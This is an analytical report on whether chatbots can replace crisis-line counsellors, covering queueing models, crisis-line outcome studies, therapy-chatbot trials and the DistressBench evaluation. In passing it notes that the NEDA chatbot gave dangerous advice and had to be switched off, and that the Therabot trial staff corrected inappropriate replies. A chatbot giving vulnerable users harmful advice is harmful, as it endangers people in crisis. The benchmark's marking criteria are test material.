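| Hire one counsellor | 8 | 30 | 6 | 4.3 minutes | 7% |
| Chatbot, remaining contacts unchanged | 6 | 30 | 5 | 3.5 minutes | 7% |
| The same, with one post cut | 6 | 30 | 4 | 15.3 minutes | 15% |
| Chatbot, harder contacts left | 6 | 36 | 5 | 10.6 minutes | 12% |
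| The same, with one post cut | 6 | 36 | 4 | 71 minutes | 21% |

A supplier would probably show the board the third row, in which the chatbot does slightly better than a sixth counsellor. A finance director might prefer the fourth, in which the line cuts a post and the wait still falls a little. Both rows use an average of 30 minutes for the remaining contacts, but if the chatbot takes the simple contacts, which averaged 12 minutes, the others must have averaged 36.

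With five counsellors, the chatbot still helps, though only about half as much as the supplier promised. With four, the spare capacity falls to 0.4 of a counsellor and the mean wait rises to 71 minutes, because the managers have removed one counsellor while the chatbot takes over only two-fifths of a counsellor's work. The four-counsellor plan does worse than today's service if the remaining contacts lengthen by more than about half a minute.

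The 36 minutes is an assumption, and real lines may see a smaller change. The best data on this come from Open Up, a round-the-clock text service for young people in Hong Kong. *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation* (Chiang, Law and Yip, 2024) reports that its chats averaged 50 minutes for people at low risk, 72 for medium risk and 92 for high risk or crisis. Low-risk chats made up 89% of the total. If a chatbot took a quarter of all chats, chosen at random from the low-risk ones, the average for the rest would rise only from about 53 minutes to 54. With a similar change, the invented service would have a mean wait of 17 minutes with four counsellors, close to today's. If the chatbot took every low-risk chat, the average length of the remaining chats would rise to 73 minutes.

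The length of the remaining contacts therefore depends on which ones the chatbot takes. Managers can measure it before cutting any jobs by running the chatbot for a few months with the full staff and recording the handling time of every contact that still reaches a counsellor.

The four-counsellor plan has another weakness, even if the remaining contacts stay short. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice and the line has to switch it off, as NEDA did, eight contacts an hour will again take up all four counsellors' time. With no spare capacity, the queue will grow until the line adds staff.

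The formula is also useful for checking complaints about idle staff. The standard in Vibrant's forecast is to answer 85% of contacts within 20 seconds. To meet it, the invented line would need seven counsellors, who would be busy only 57% of the time. Their idle time makes quick answers possible.

Sharing a queue reduces the idle time a line needs to keep waits short. A line four times as large, with 32 contacts an hour and 20 counsellors, would keep its staff as busy as the five-counsellor line does today, but its mean wait would be under two minutes instead of 16.6. Several small lines that pooled their calls could get much of this benefit without a chatbot.

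Real demand is less steady than in the example. A manager who averages arrivals over a whole day may find eight contacts an hour and conclude that five counsellors are enough, even though 12 contacts an hour arrive in the evening, when more than six counsellors are needed. Managers should therefore run the formula separately for each hour of the week.

### People who hang up

In practice, very few people would wait 71 minutes. Most would hang up, which shortens the queue for the rest, so Erlang C overestimates waits on a busy line. The harm is abandoned contacts rather than long waits. In the last row of the table, about 21% of people in the human queue hang up. That is about 31 a day, compared with 27 before the chatbot, even though a quarter of contacts no longer join that queue. The people who still join it have the harder problems.

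With people hanging up at that rate, its mean wait would be only about two minutes, because those who leave stop adding to the average. A manager who reported the wait without the abandonment figure could present this as a success.

Erlang A also has a limitation, because it assumes that people who hang up never call back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of call centres for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, used a model that included repeat calls, which add to congestion. Under some targets, Erlang A gave staffing levels up to 84% lower than the model with repeat calls.

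That gap is probably too large for a crisis line. People who apply for food benefits may lose them if they don't get through, whereas a person in distress may not try a second time. But some crisis callers clearly do redial, so a line should count repeat attempts from the same number before it relies on either formula. Callers who never try again reduce the number of staff needed, but they may be the ones who most needed an answer.

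### Helplines where a chatbot answers first

The example so far assumes that the chatbot removes a quarter of contacts. In another design, every caller talks first to the chatbot, which may pass them to a human counsellor. *When AI Listens First* (2026), a paper from the business school at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Texas, models a helpline of this kind. Its generative chatbot is meant to identify who is at risk and give emotional support. People may have to wait for a counsellor, and some give up. The model is "stylized", meaning simplified to show how the parts interact, so it can't predict results for a particular line.

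Its main finding is that making the chatbot better at triage or conversation can make the helpline perform worse once the model includes congestion and abandonment.

In the invented service, this can happen with triage. Suppose the chatbot becomes more sensitive to signs of risk and sends six more people a day to the four remaining counsellors, who would already be busy about 90% of the time if nobody hung up. About three more people a day will then hang up while waiting. The change is still an improvement if the extra six are in greater danger than the people who leave. But if the chatbot has mostly become more cautious, and the counsellors take people in order of arrival, some of those who leave will be in greater danger than those who took their place.

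Warmer conversation can also cause problems. It may keep people talking to the chatbot for longer, which delays those who need a counsellor. It may persuade people who would have left to join the queue, which lengthens the wait for everyone in it. Some people will feel better and leave, which is good for most of them but bad for anyone whose danger the chatbot missed.

Chiang and colleagues report that Open Up's triage tool, a rule-based questionnaire and not a generative chatbot, rated 30% of the people it screened as high risk or in crisis, while counsellors gave that rating to 1% of those they screened. The two groups may have differed, but spot checks found that some users had exaggerated their condition to jump the queue. The service suspended the tool in November 2019 because of the strain on staff. A triage tool can be accurate in testing and still fail once users learn that certain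 answers get them seen sooner.

The SMU paper also finds that, under fairly mild conditions, developers should put all their effort into either triage or emotional support, which economists call a corner solution. If each additional unit of effort on a task brings the same gain, it makes sense to put everything into the task where that gain is larger. Splitting the effort makes sense when gains shrink as effort increases, or when progress on one task helps enough with the other. The paper finds that the right choice depends on how effective each kind of effort is and how strongly the two reinforce each other.

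This result concerns where to put limited tuning effort. It doesn't justify buying a comforting chatbot that ignores danger, because any chatbot that talks to everyone will meet people at imminent risk. Boards can use the result to question suppliers who promise both excellent triage and excellent support, by asking which they optimised for and what happened to the other. Suppliers should also be able to say how long users wait before giving up and how many the chatbot passes on. The paper advises helplines to establish such figures before they develop a chatbot, because the answer can change with them.

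Adding a chatbot may not reduce the optimal number of staff, according to *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a model of commercial call centres. Instead, it may become worthwhile for human agents to change how they resolve problems and give better service.

### A model tested on the Dutch line 113

The SMU model describes a kind of service that barely exists yet. De Boer and colleagues built their model from the records of an existing service, 113, covering around 250,000 chats and 175,000 phone calls between 2016 and 2021. The records contained only times and durations, with nothing that could identify a caller.

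At 113, human staff already do the triage that a chatbot might take over. A triage worker first checks whether each person who starts a chat needs emergency care or has come to the wrong service. During the day, about half of chats go on to a counsellor. Phone calls skip triage. Counsellors who become free take waiting chats before waiting calls.

The model divides a counsellor's time on each contact into four parts: warm-up to prepare, the conversation, notes, and cool-down to recover. Phone conversations last about 18 minutes. Chats last 19 minutes in triage and 34 after it. Each triage worker can handle up to five chats at once, and at that load spends less than four minutes of staff time per chat. Automating triage at a line like this would free little staff time, since the conversation afterwards takes about nine times as much.

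Staff estimate that the cool-down averages only two minutes, but leaving it out of a plan can make the estimated wait much too short. If the invented line's 30 minutes does not include the cool-down, the true figure is 32, and the mean wait with five counsellors is 29 minutes instead of 16.6. Managers under pressure may be tempted to skip the cool-down to save time.

De Boer and colleagues tested the model by feeding it the actual arrivals and staffing and comparing the waits it produced with the real ones. Both averaged about 80 seconds for phone calls, and the chat results also agreed closely. This is good evidence that the model's structure is right, but weaker evidence about what would happen if 113 cut staff. The line was coping well and few contacts went unanswered, so the researchers had little data on how long people wait before giving up and used estimates from staff. Those estimates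 hardly affect the results when waits average 80 seconds, but they would matter a great deal on an overloaded line.

The Dutch model measures waiting and the SMU paper adds the chatbot's role in triage and support, but neither shows what a particular chatbot would do on a particular line. The Dutch model has no chatbot, so it can't show how often one would miss a person at risk. It also gives every counsellor the same average handling time and leaves out burnout. De Boer and colleagues found no significant difference in handling time between volunteers and professionals, but noted that the professionals may have been taking the harder cases.

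Models like these may be most useful for improving the rota, which is cheap to change and easy to change back, before anyone buys a chatbot. Open Up had hired more counsellors and increased its advertising at the same time, and the share of users it reached hardly changed. Chiang and colleagues then simulated the service to estimate how many staff each shift needed, with arrivals that changed through the day, overlapping shifts and separate patterns for repeat users. After Open Up used these estimates to schedule its staff, the share of users who reached a counsellor rose from 37% to 55%. There was no comparison group, and demand during the pandemic was volatile, so the new rota may not account for all of the increase.

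## Measuring what the human service achieves

The calculations so far cover contacts, minutes and people who hang up, but not whether talking to a counsellor helps. Without knowing that, a board can't tell whether a chatbot would do better or worse. Fairly good evidence shows that people feel better by the end of a conversation with a crisis line. Evidence about the following weeks is more limited, and researchers disagree about whether crisis lines reduce suicide deaths.

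### What researchers measure

Most studies compare a person's distress at the start and end of the conversation. The person may rate it, a researcher may listen in and rate it (known as silent monitoring), or software may count words in a transcript. This comparison can overstate the service's effect, because people tend to call at their worst moment and some would have felt better an hour later anyway.

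Suicidal intent is closer to the purpose of a suicide line. Researchers in Quebec used a seven-point scale of "suicidal urgency", which runs from thinking about suicide without a plan to having decided to act within 24 hours. Across 1,206 calls, urgency fell in 16%, rose in about 8% and stayed the same in 76%. These figures may understate the benefit of the calls, because a caller who starts near the bottom of the scale has little room to improve.

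Follow-up interviews can establish whether suicidal thoughts came back, though only among people who agree to an interview and then answer the phone.

Researchers also check whether people used the referrals they got. In one study of 654 callers whom counsellors at the US national line had referred for care, 42% followed through. The share was 60% among those with health insurance and 36% among those without, so referral figures depend partly on things counsellors can't control. Medical records are more reliable than interviews, but few lines can use them. The Veterans Crisis Line can, because the same department runs the line and the hospitals. In a study of 13,444 of its callers, most came in for care within a week of the referral.

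Deaths matter most, but a single line can rarely measure its effect on them because too few occur. Male users of a Hong Kong telephone helpline for older people died by suicide at a rate of about 86 per 100,000. At that rate, a service with 10,000 users would expect around nine deaths, and a change that prevented one of them would be indistinguishable from chance. The rate among the helpline's male users was 2.6 times that of older men in general, probably because the helpline reached people in more danger, not because it harmed them.

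### Why there are so few controlled trials

The cleanest test would randomly assign callers to a counsellor or to no answer and then compare them, but no responsible service would leave people unanswered when they might be about to kill themselves. Most lines are also anonymous, and many people contact them only once, so researchers would struggle to find the unanswered callers afterwards. The waiting list that Tessa's researchers used wouldn't work either, because a person in crisis can't wait six months for help.

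Researchers can still randomize peripheral parts of the service without denying anyone help. The Dutch line 113, for example, showed randomly chosen visitors to its website a short message meant to overcome their reluctance to make contact. In the trial of 772 people, 33% of those who saw the message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 36% of those who didn't, so the message made no detectable difference.

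Without a control group, researchers can't separate the effect of a call from the recovery that would have happened anyway. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018 and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomized trials, and one of those had serious reporting errors. Many studies left out the callers in most danger. Hoffberg and colleagues concluded that high-quality evidence was lacking but still supported continuing and expanding the lines.

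Low response is the other big problem. The Quebec researchers got follow-up results for only 8.7% of their original calls. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* (Mazzer, Curll and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of chat users in which 33% completed the survey. If two-thirds of respondents in such a survey found the chat helpful, the share of all users it helped could be anything from 22%, if it helped nobody who skipped the survey, to 89%, if it helped all of them. The true figure is surely somewhere in between, but a board should be wary of any percentage reported without a response rate.

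### What telephone callers report

Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and her colleagues have done much of the research on American crisis lines. For the most recent study of telephone callers, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called one of 12 centres between April 2020 and August 2021. The interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call.

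Nearly 98% of the callers said the call had helped them. When asked how much the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 70% answered "a lot" and 18.5% "a little", which together make up the study's headline figure of 88%. Another 10% said they had not been at risk of acting on their thoughts, and fewer than 2% said the call had not stopped them at all. Just over half of the callers had attempted suicide before.

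However, 41% of the callers interviewed had had suicidal thoughts again by the time of the interview. In the same group's 2007 study, the figure was 43%. Callers in that study became less hopeless over the following weeks, but their intent to die did not keep falling. A call seems to help most people through the immediate crisis without ending the underlying problem, and that immediate help is roughly what a crisis line promises.

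The sample is better than most, but it is not a random sample of callers. Counsellors asked 1,169 people for permission to pass on their details, and 77% agreed. The researchers then picked some of these at random and interviewed about 70% of those who were eligible, so the effective response rate was a little over half of the people approached. Counsellors did not approach callers who needed emergency services and could not approach those who had hung up, and these two groups are the most likely to have had a bad experience.

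Callers who believe the call saved their life also can't know what they would have done without it, so their belief doesn't show that it did. SAMHSA funded the research through Vibrant, which runs the network, and one of the researchers works at Vibrant.

The findings about counsellors may be more useful to a board. Callers rated how well the counsellor had connected with them, worked with them on their problems and dealt with their safety. Those who gave high ratings had better results on every outcome. Gratitude could lead callers to rate a counsellor highly, but it is harder to see how it would explain why these callers were also less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. Getting a referral for mental health treatment made no detectable difference to any outcome. A chatbot that mainly hands out referrals would therefore copy the part of the call with the least evidence behind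 it.

### The trial of counsellor training

The strongest evidence that counsellors' skill matters comes from a trial that Gould's group ran in 2008 and 2009. They gave a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) to centres in the national network in random order, and compared trained centres with those still waiting. Silent monitors then rated 1,507 calls.

Callers who spoke to trained counsellors had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call. If 40% of callers to untrained counsellors had improved, about 54% would have improved with trained ones. Callers to trained counsellors also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful, though these differences were smaller. The training did not make counsellors more likely to ask about suicide plans or previous attempts.

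The trial did not compare a call with no call, but it does show that what the counsellor does changes how the caller feels by the end of the call. A chatbot that merely keeps the conversation going therefore can't be counted on to achieve the same result. A board could also spend the money on a training course, which might improve a line with mediocre results more than a chatbot would.

Training counsellors does not always improve outcomes. The Dutch line 113 trained chat counsellors in motivational interviewing, a technique for drawing out people's own reasons to change. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (2022) reports a non-randomized trial with 756 visitors, who improved about as much with the trained counsellors as with the others.

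### Phone, text and chat compared

Research on written conversations is newer. Hoffberg and colleagues found only three studies of chat and none of text messaging. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers research up to September 2025 and includes nine studies of telephone services and seven of written ones. All the services with trained counsellors reported reductions in distress, in places as different as Taiwan, Lebanon and Belgium. This agreement should not count for too much, because Spahn and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and studies with the same flaw will tend to agree.

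The exception was a moderated forum where suicidal people supported one another without a counsellor. Of 106 users who answered a survey, 35% felt better afterwards, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse.

Gould and colleagues list how many people found each of the main American services helpful:

| Service | People asked | Method | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| National line, by phone | Suicidal callers | Interview | 98% |
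| Crisis Text Line | Texters, suicidal or not | Automated survey | Nearly 90% |
| Veterans Crisis Line | Suicidal users | Interview | 82% |
| National line, by chat | Suicidal chatters | Automated survey | 67% |

Phone's 31-point lead over chat may be partly real, but we can't tell from this table how much of it is. The phone callers spoke to a sympathetic interviewer who was paying them $50, while the chatters filled in a form on a screen. The groups probably also differed in age and in how unwell they were, and nobody had randomly assigned them to phone or chat.

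Comparing a chatbot with a helpline carries the same risk. A chatbot supplier's automated survey results will look bad next to interviews with helpline callers, and good next to a survey that only unhappy callers answered. Both services need the same questions, asked in the same way at the same point.

Nearly half of suicidal texters at Crisis Text Line said they were less suicidal by the end of the conversation, and the share was about the same for the national chat service. Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) describes the charity's own larger analysis of more than 450,000 texters from 2016 to 2023, which found the service similarly effective across gender, ethnicity and sexual identity. Even a sample that large can't correct for texters who never answered the survey.

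Outcomes are hard to measure even without surveys. Dutch researchers read 526 chat logs from the line 113 and tried to rate whether users had become more or less torn about suicide. They could not rate 64% of the logs because there was too little information. Of the remaining users, 156 showed no change, 18 improved and 15 got worse. Spahn and colleagues summarise the study's results as comparable to those of telephone services, while Hoffberg and colleagues stress its mixed findings. Neither reading is wrong, because the study also rated the counsellors' behaviour and the users' mood, but a board's impression would depend on which summary it read.

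### Counting words in Australian chats

Mazzer and colleagues used software instead of surveys or human raters. Lifeline Australia, a national crisis service, gave them all 20,569 chats that its staff had answered between April and June 2023. They kept the 6,618 in which the user had sent at least ten messages and divided each into a beginning, a middle and an end. Crisis supporters and people who had used such services had helped them list 137 terms that signal distress and 163 that signal suicidality. The software counted how often users typed these terms.

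Distress words fell sharply from beginning to end (d = 0.79, where 0.8 is conventionally large), and suicidality words fell moderately (d = 0.49). The method is promising because it costs little, includes people who would never fill in a survey, and could run on every conversation a service has.

Still, distress words can become less frequent for reasons other than a fall in distress. People explain their troubles at the start of a chat and say thank you at the end. The counts for these two lists were not adjusted for length, so shorter messages towards the end would reduce them even if the person felt no better. Use of positive emotion words also fell slightly, which suggests that people were using fewer emotional words overall. Some of the listed words are also ambiguous. "Safe" is among the ten most frequent suicidality terms, and a user making a safety plan will type it often.

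The study has no comparison group and leaves out two-thirds of the answered chats. Some of those people may have got a quick answer, while others may have lost patience or had second thoughts. A service evaluating itself should examine these short conversations most closely, because a chatbot and a human could differ most in them.

### 988 and suicide deaths

In April 2026, JAMA published a research letter by Patel, Liu and Jena that linked the launch of 988 to fewer suicide deaths among young people. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the method. The researchers fitted a model to national death records from 1999 up to the launch, allowing for trends and seasons. They then projected how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if the earlier pattern had continued. The model predicted 39,901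 deaths, but 35,529 occurred, which is 4,372 or 11.0% fewer (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

The researchers made several sensible checks. Cancer deaths in the same age group stayed on trend, so the model was not simply predicting too many deaths of every kind. England, which did not launch a new national number, saw no similar fall. The result also held when they left the pandemic years out of the model.

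The most obvious rival explanation is that the trend was about to turn anyway. Suicide among young Americans rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), and the model in effect assumes that the rise would have continued. The confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. Deaths among people over 65, who use 988 less, were also 4.5% below projection, a hint that part of the fall had other causes.

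Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages, and that the large fall appeared once they broke the figures down by age. There was good reason to look at young people, who use the line most. But when researchers divide data into groups and report the most striking one, the result is more likely to be due to chance.

At first sight, the comparison between states is the most persuasive part of the letter. In the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%), deaths were 18.2% below projection. In the ten where they rose least (by 24%), deaths were 10.6% below projection.

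The national fall, however, was 11.0%, barely more than in the ten states with the lowest uptake. If the group figures are consistent with the national one, the 30 states in the middle must have had a smaller fall than the bottom ten, because the top ten, which include New York, Virginia and Indiana, pull the average up. Deaths would then not have fallen steadily as calls rose. The researchers may have modelled each group separately, in which case the figures won't match exactly, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

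Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, pointed out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. The evidence on whether other services grew is mixed. A RAND study covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Most Mental Health Crisis Services Did Not Increase With 988 Launch* found small declines in the availability of mobile crisis response and suicide prevention services. KFF, citing a survey of state agencies, reports that the volume of mobile crisis work rose 40% from 2022. Both findings can be true if fewer facilities were each handling more work.

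The letter also seems to conflict with the result from Hansen and colleagues, who detected no extra fall in deaths where call centres improved most, but the two studies measure slightly different things. Hansen and colleagues compared states, which can't reveal an effect that all states shared, and the short, memorable number launched in every state on the same day. The letter's national projection can capture a shared effect, but it also captures the effects of everything else that happened after July 2022.

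It seems more likely than not that 988 prevented some deaths among young people, but unlikely that it prevented all 4,372. The study has limited relevance for a board considering a chatbot because it concerns a better-funded human service with an easier-to-remember number, and it doesn't estimate what would happen if software answered instead.

### Where human services fail

Outcome studies cover only people who got an answer. In the worst month for 988's chat service, counsellors answered about 70% of chats. If two-thirds of the people they answered found the chat helpful, the service helped about 47 of every 100 people who tried to reach it. The share of people a chatbot helps should be compared with this lower figure.

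Some answered calls go badly. In 2003 and 2004, silent monitors listened to 1,431 calls to an American network that preceded the national line. In half of the calls, counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts, and 16% of calls fell below the researchers' minimum standard, for instance because the counsellor showed no empathy or respect. In four calls, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead and kill themselves. In two others, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the counsellor had not.

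Practice has improved since then, though unevenly. Monitors who listened to 241 calls at ten accredited Californian centres in 2014 found that counsellors asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls at centres in the national network and 52% at the others. Only about 200 of America's 573 hotline centres belonged to the network in 2024, according to KFF.

Experience seems to matter more than whether helpers are paid. In the Quebec study, volunteers did as well as paid staff overall, but suicidal urgency rose during 12% of calls with helpers who had under 140 hours' experience, compared with 5% of calls with more experienced helpers. High turnover is therefore a safety problem as well as a staffing one. If a line loses experienced helpers after announcing a chatbot, its human service will look worse than it used to when managers compare it with the chatbot.

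Unwanted emergency visits are the failure that callers fear most. Gould's group studied 491 calls from 2012 in which counsellors judged the caller to be at imminent risk. About three-quarters of these callers cooperated in making themselves safe. Counsellors sent emergency services to the rest without their agreement. Volunteers had more than twice the odds of doing this, and counsellors who worked longer shifts did it less. These were the most dangerous calls, and a 2024 white paper cited in Scientific American found that involuntary rescues are rare across all contacts. But many people in a recent survey mentioned forced hospitalisation as a concern about 988, and some of them will presumably never call.

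*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026) is based on interviews with 39 young Americans who had experienced suicidal thoughts. They liked the privacy of texting and the chance to edit what they wrote, but found many conversations generic. In Gould and colleagues' study of telephone callers, 43% of the 21 Asian callers said the call had helped them a lot, compared with about 70% or more in other groups. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference is a reason for a service to check its own figures.

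None of this justifies using a chatbot by itself, because a chatbot can also skip the question or misread the answer, and a line can often fix these failures with supervision and training. But a board should compare a proposed chatbot with its own service as it is, rather than with an ideal counsellor.

### What to measure before changing anything

A small service can collect most of the following with its existing staff. It should do so before anyone announces a decision, because morale, staffing and the mix of callers may change afterwards.

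| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| People who tried to make contact, got an answer or gave up | Phone and chat logs, by channel and hour |
| Conversations that ended early | Count those under ten user messages, or a few minutes by phone, and read a sample |
| Distress at the start and end | One question on the same scale both times, reported with the response rate |
| Suicidal urgency at the start and end | Counsellor's rating, with a second person checking a sample; report those who got worse |
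| Whether the counsellor asked about suicide and met the minimum standard | Two reviewers score at least 200 randomly chosen recordings or transcripts |
| Emergency dispatches, with and without agreement | Supervisor's log, including whether responders reached the person |
| Referrals used, and whether suicidal thoughts returned | A call after about two weeks to people who consent |
| Complaints, serious incidents and known deaths | A single register with dates |

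The survey needs enough responses to detect a meaningful drop in helpfulness. Suppose 67% of users currently find the service helpful and the board wants to know if that falls to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the service needs about 740 survey responses before the change and 740 after. If a third of users respond, that means about 2,200 contacts in each period. A line that gets 20 contacts a week can't reach that number in a reasonable time and should rely more on reading transcripts.

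Transcript reviews are also imprecise. If reviewers find that counsellors skipped the suicide question in a quarter of 200 conversations, the true share is probably between 19% and 31%. If they find no dangerous replies in 200 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

Measurement must not drive people away. On a Canadian suicide-prevention website, many users gave up when the triage form asked for personal information. One question before the conversation and one after it is probably as much as a person in distress will tolerate, and the counsellor should skip both in an emergency. Ideally, the service should collect data for a full year, since demand varies with the season. If it can't wait that long, it should at least compare the same months before and after the change, and ask the chatbot's users the same questions it asked the counsellors' users.

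## Judging how chatbots respond to people in crisis

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people in crisis to a chatbot or a human crisis line and compared how they fared. Any argument for replacing counsellors therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from trials of therapy chatbots, nearly all with people who were not in crisis, and from ratings of chatbots' written replies to fictional people in crisis. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), a research agenda, describes human text services as the closest available evidence on whether written support can help young people in a suicidal crisis.

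### The nearest comparisons

Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, came closest to a head-to-head test. In late 2022 and early 2023 they randomly assigned 124 Hong Kong parents to a chatbot or a nurse hotline. On a 27-point scale, average depression scores fell by 1.5 points with the chatbot and 0.7 with the nurses, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anxiety and satisfaction did not differ reliably either.

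The researchers concluded that the chatbot was comparable to the hotline, but a board should give this finding little weight. The parents' average depression score at the start was about 5, the bottom of the mild range, so neither service had much room to improve it. All 62 people in the chatbot group finished the study, but 21 of the 62 in the nurse group dropped out, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The questionnaires cover the past two weeks, yet participants filled them in again straight after the conversation. The chatbot also drew on a database about COVID-19 vaccination and health rules, so many of the conversations were probably practical enquiries.

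One small trial involved suicidal patients. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a pilot test of Jaspr Health, a tablet app that takes emergency-department patients through established suicide-prevention steps. Patients who used it received more of the recommended care than the comparison group, and they were less agitated and more satisfied. This is encouraging for software used alongside hospital staff, but the trial can't show what would happen if someone used the app alone at home.

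### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for another four, and the rest went on a waiting list. (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the number of participants as 106, apparently counting only those who got the chatbot.) Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot in all three groups, at four weeks and at eight. Participants used it for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist.

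The Therabot trial excluded people who were receiving treatment for active suicidality, according to the registry entry that Veeva reproduces, as well as people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Even so, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, or about once for every seven people with access to the chatbot. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The results therefore apply to a chatbot monitored by researchers, and a service that used it without monitoring would be relying on an untested system.

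The eating-disorder group resembled the women in the Tessa trial. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that these participants were at high risk but did not have an established disorder, so the result is about prevention. That result offers little support for using a chatbot on a helpline whose callers are already ill.

Other studies have similar gaps:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Limit for a crisis line |
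|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 305 adults using a mental health chatbot | None | Two of the four authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI |
| Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) | 185 adults recruited online | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | No human service in the comparison |
| *GenAI-DBT* (2026) | 45 university students learning mindfulness skills | A website and a simpler chatbot | Excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts |

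*GenAI-DBT* screened students with the PHQ-9 and excluded anyone who gave a positive answer to its ninth question, the one about suicide that Kaiser left out of its online tool. This was reasonable, because a small study of mindfulness training should not enroll people who may be in danger.

Therapy chatbots seem to help some people with milder problems. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In the earliest trial, college students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved more than students who received only information (d ≈ 0.44, a moderate effect). I think this is reasonable evidence for offering such a chatbot to people with low mood who are waiting for treatment. It is almost no evidence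 for using one with someone at immediate risk of suicide, because the trials mostly excluded such people.

### How DistressBench marks a reply

Most research on chatbots and crises tests their replies, and the most detailed test so far is DistressBench. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), most of them at Scale AI, published it in October. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 had one user message and nearly all the others had three. The researchers collected replies from 25 models.

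Each conversation has its own marking scheme of about ten yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 20. An illustrative scheme in the paper gives 18 points for providing the 988 number and 12 for acknowledging the person's pain without agreeing that things are hopeless. If those were the only two criteria, a reply that only gave the number would score 18 out of 30, or 60%. A language model drafted most of the schemes, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added many of their own.

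Three language models judge whether each reply meets each criterion, and the majority verdict is used. Because using language models to judge chatbots can seem circular, the researchers compared the panel's verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 conversations. The panel agreed with the individual clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another. A second panel of three different models graded more strictly but ranked the 25 models being tested in almost the same order.

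The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4%. The overall score hides large differences between skills:

| Skill | Median model | Best model on that skill |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shame and lectures | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Showing compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
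| Pointing to the right help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Giving steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters less than it seems to because, although the drafting software put a disclaimer into nearly every scheme, the clinicians cut its weight to about 5% of the total. The row above it is more worrying, because calming people down is a large part of a counsellor's job.

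Model answers by clinicians scored 98.7%, but this is not a human baseline, because the clinicians had the marking scheme and most were editing an answer that a language model had drafted from it. Rein and colleagues say the figure shows only that a good reply can satisfy the criteria. A counsellor on a text line would probably score far lower, partly because counsellors send short messages and spread over an hour what the test looks for in one reply. The gap between 88.4% and 98.7% therefore does not show how chatbots compare with working counsellors.

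Longer replies had more chances to meet the criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, about three minutes' reading, while the typical model wrote 320. After a statistical adjustment for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may penalize long replies too much, since a safety plan needs some length, but a frightened person may not read a reply that long.

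### What the 35% figure means

The most quoted result is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for getting the person to help. Nix's article in TIME that month, under a headline about chatbots failing users in crisis, was very probably about DistressBench, so a board that sees both should not count them as two studies.

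A missed step could be small, such as naming a general hotline when the clinician wanted a particular service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% included some route to human help, and 77% mentioned a crisis line or emergency service. In 18%, the last reply did not include a route to human help.

Applying these shares to the headline figure shows that, of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, about 6% ended with a reply that pointed to no human help (35.3% × 18%), and about 2% never mentioned any human help (35.3% × 5.5%). That is far better than "a third fail to refer" suggests. But the calculation leaves out the conversations where a model did not meet every recognition criterion, which by my arithmetic were nearly a third of the total.

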